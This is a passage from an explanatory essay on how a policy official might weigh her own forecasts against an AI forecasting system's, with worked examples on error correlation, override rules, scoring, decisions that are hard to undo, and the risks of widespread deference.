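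No fixed weight is safe for every pair of forecasters. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and co-authors that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse forecaster.

### When the system's quality is uncertain

So far, the official has known how accurate the system is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what someone can do when she doesn't. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity with some error. The person knows how accurate she is. She also knows how the AI's estimates relate to hers, because she can ask it about as many cases as she likes. But true values are hard to obtain, so she knows only a range for how closely the AI's estimates track them. She wants a rule that beats her own estimate at every point in that range.

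Under the rule, the overseer predicts the AI's estimate from her own. She then moves her estimate slightly up if the AI's is higher than she predicted, or slightly down if it is lower.

Suppose the AI's estimate is surprisingly high. The truth may be higher than the overseer thought, or the AI may have erred upwards. If their errors are negatively correlated, an upward error by the AI means that she has probably erred downwards, so either case is a reason to raise her estimate. A small enough step towards the AI's estimate is therefore sure to help on average, as long as the AI's estimates track the truth to at least some known degree.

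If the errors are positively correlated, she has probably erred upwards along with the AI, which is a reason to move down. She then has reasons to move in both directions, and without knowing how good the AI is, she can't always tell which is stronger. Byun and Wilder prove that some step in the direction of the surprise is still sure to help if and only if

γ < δR.

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest between the AI's estimates and the truth. R is the share of the variance in her estimates that comes from error. The guaranteed reduction in mean squared error is (δR − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's estimates.

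For example, let the true values and the AI's estimates both have a variance of 1, with R = 0.6 and δ = 0.5. Then γ must be below 0.3. If it is 0.1, her mean squared error is sure to fall by at least 0.2² = 0.04, from 0.60 to 0.56 or lower. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, almost any new information in its estimates would help her.

The theorem is of limited use to the official because it compares the combination only with the person's own estimates. Someone who is sure that the AI tracks the truth at least as closely as she does always meets the condition, unless the two sets of estimates are perfectly correlated. But she could also improve on her own estimates by deferring to the AI, and the theorem doesn't show whether adding her own judgement would be better still. It is most useful to someone who isn't sure that the AI is better than she is.

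Byun and Wilder extend the rule to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. The person reverses her own decision only if reversing it is worthwhile even under the most pessimistic assumption about the AI.

### Do people and AI systems make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 with expert human forecasters on 181 questions from ForecastBench, using 7,383 human forecasts. They also compared GPT-5-mini with people who forecast the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the surveys. Both correlations are positive, which is the difficult case.

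They then tried to make the AI's errors less like people's, for example by telling it to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason differently. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task, when they asked for contrarian forecasts of survey results. Adding these forecasts cut the mean squared error from 0.00524, the best achievable with the human forecasts alone, to 0.00490, even though they were less accurate than the AI's ordinary forecasts (0.0351 against 0.0285). Less accurate AI forecasts can therefore be more useful when combined with people's. But people were far more accurate than the AI on this task, which is the reverse of the official's situation.

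The ForecastBench figures are hard to believe. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives an expected score of about 0.333 for random forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the general public's. Scores on different question sets aren't directly comparable, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out, and a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. Neither fact explains why experts would do worse than random forecasts.

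GPT-5's scores are just as odd. It scored 0.451 with ordinary instructions and 0.216 when told to be unreasonable and forecast the opposite of what most people would. This could be because some outcomes in the data were reversed or matched to the wrong questions, but we can't tell from the published figures. Such errors would also inflate the correlation, because people and the AI would both seem badly wrong on the same questions.

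Correct data could still show a high correlation between forecasters' errors, because the same unpredictable outcome affects every forecast of a yes-or-no event. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above zero was too high. When the official forecasts 70% or 30%, the system forecasts 90% or 10%, and their evidence is independent, their errors still have a correlation of 0.55. So a high correlation between errors doesn't show that two forecasters share evidence.

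A better test is to measure the correlation between forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group, forecasts based on independent evidence are uncorrelated. This test is also closer to the condition in Byun and Wilder's theorem, which concerns errors with the true value held fixed.

Even a well-measured relationship between human and AI forecasts may not hold for a new subject. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the two forecasts on some topics and then used them on another. For surveys about immigration attitudes, the error was six times as large as with weights fitted to that topic. For surveys about gender norms, it was slightly smaller than with weights fitted to that topic. An official who has learned how much weight to give her own forecasts on tariffs can't assume that the same weight is right for wheat bans.

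### Rules for using the forecast

The official will rarely have enough data to calculate a weight, but she often doesn't need an exact one. If she should buy wheat whenever a ban is more than 50% likely, she would decide against buying only if she gave her own 30% forecast more than two-thirds of the weight. If her errors and the system's are uncorrelated, that much weight would be justified only if the system's mean squared error were more than twice hers. On questions like those in the system's record, she can therefore start from its forecast and depart from it only for good reasons.

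She should still write down her own forecast before she sees the system's. Once she has seen the 90%, she can't tell what she would have thought without it, and her opinion is no longer independent evidence. The hybrid confirmation tree depends on the same kind of independence. Her written forecasts also give her a record to score and let her count how often she and the system disagree. She may defend a number once she has committed to it, and people already tend to give advice too little weight, so she should treat her forecast as data and still use the system's number as her starting point. If she has hundreds of questions, she can write forecasts for a random sample.

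She should override the forecast only if she can name evidence the system lacks and explain why it lacks it, or if she has evidence that it misread the question. A vague sense that the forecast is too high may come from news the system has already used. If she often imagines she has new evidence, overriding will make her forecasts worse overall, even if she sometimes does have it. Naming the evidence also helps her decide how much to change the forecast. Suppose the system puts the chance of a ban at 90%, and a shipping agent tells her that the neighbour's state grain trader has booked ships for October. If such bookings are four times as common when no ban follows, and the booking is unrelated to the system's evidence apart from its link to the ban, the odds of a ban fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69%.

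An experienced official may sense that something is wrong before she can say what. Under this rule, she can still record such hunches as forecasts without acting on them. If they turn out to improve on the system's forecasts, she will have a reason to start using them.

If she is free to disclose the booking, she should tell the system about it and ask for the forecast again. The system may interpret the booking better than she can, because it may know that the trader books ships every October and often cancels. She should leave out her own 30% so that it doesn't influence the answer. To test whether the system is responding to the evidence, she can say in a separate chat that the trader hasn't booked any ships. If the forecast falls by the same amount in both chats, the system is probably responding to the follow-up question instead. Once the system has properly accounted for the booking,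 she shouldn't adjust for it again.

She should log every override and score both forecasts. She can score both regardless of which one she acted on, unless her decision affected the outcome. Suppose she lowers twenty 90% forecasts to 60%. If eight of the events don't happen, her Brier score is 0.24 and the system's is 0.33, where lower is better. If only three don't happen, hers is 0.19 and the system's is 0.13. She should also record what kind of cue she used for each override, because phone calls from ministers may improve her forecasts while gossip from traders makes them worse.

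She should lean less on the forecast where the system has no record. That means moving towards the best alternative, which may be a base rate or another forecaster instead of her own opinion. For instance, the system has no record to support its forecast that a purchase contract would cut the chance of a ban to 40%. Suppose she thinks it as likely as not that the system can forecast such effects, and would otherwise assume that a contract changes nothing. Her probability of a ban with a contract is then

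½ × 40% + ½ × 90% = 65%.

If the forecast passes the checks that don't need an outcome, she can give it somewhat more than half the weight.

She should also give the forecast less weight when the system, or the company behind it, has a stake in what she does. As the grain trader example showed, even a long, well-calibrated record doesn't remove this problem, so she should look for a second forecaster with nothing to gain from her decision.

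### Decisions that are hard to undo

If the official has to decide now and can't change course later, only her final probability matters. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system's 90% is right and a 20% chance that her 30% is. Her probability of a ban is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%,

and she should act just as she would if she were sure that the chance was 78%.

Her doubt about the forecast matters if she can wait and learn more. Suppose a ten-year contract with a more distant supplier costs 60 million and saves 100 million if the neighbour bans exports. If she signs now, her expected gain is 0.78 × 100 − 60 = 18 million. Suppose also that next month's harvest figures will show whether the system's 90% or her 30% is right. There is an 80% chance that they will support the 90%, in which case she will sign and expect to gain 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30 million, and a 20% chance that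 they will support the 30%, in which case she will walk away. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 million, minus the cost of the delay, so she should wait if the delay costs less than 6 million. If she had been sure of the 78%, the figures couldn't have changed her decision and she would have had no reason to wait.

Even when she doubts the forecast, she may have reason to act. Buying wheat before 30 September is easier to reverse than waiting, because she can resell the wheat at a loss but may not be able to buy any after a ban. She can also pay to make a decision easier to undo. If the supplier let her cancel the contract next month for 10 million, signing now would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 million. That beats waiting if the delay would cost more than 2 million.

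When a forecast is very low, a little doubt can change the probability itself a great deal. Suppose the system gives a 1% chance that the country will run out of grain this winter. If there is a 5% chance that it has misunderstood the question, and the real chance would then be 20%, her probability should be

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

nearly twice the forecast. She should therefore check a reassuring forecast about a possible disaster more carefully than an equally confident forecast about something minor.

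### If everyone defers

An official who follows these rules will defer most of the time, and Lange warns that she may lose skill as a result. In the example of the thousand forecasts, her overrides helped when she noticed the cue in 80% of the cases where it was present and imagined it in 5% of the others. If years of deferring reduced the 80% to 50%, her overrides would make the forecasts worse.

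How much skill people lose is less clear. The novices who judged images of blood cells became slightly more accurate on their own after practising with an AI, which suggests that people can learn while using one. But a short experiment with novices can't show what happens to an expert who copies an AI for years. The official can guard against this loss by making and scoring her own forecasts on a sample of questions. If her scores get worse, she should override the AI less and practise more.

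Widespread deference also means that many people make the same mistake at once. Suppose ministries in ten countries answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. On average, three of them are wrong, but at least eight are wrong on only about one question in 600. If all ten defer to a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the average falls to one, but all ten are wrong on one question in ten. That may be worse if the countries rely on one another for help, because a country that runs out of grain can borrow from the others only if they have some left.

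Deference also makes agreement harder to interpret. If ten officials say 90% after consulting the same system, their ministers may mistake this for ten independent opinions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that naive use of AI advice can undermine the benefits of human diversity and expertise. Officials can preserve some of that diversity by reporting both their final forecasts and the ones they wrote down before consulting the system.

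But avoiding shared mistakes by refusing to defer would, in this example, triple the average number of ministries that get a question wrong. The ministries could instead use several accurate systems that draw on different sources, since systems that all read the same reports would tend to make the same mistakes. They could also hold a common grain reserve large enough to cover a mistake that all of them make.
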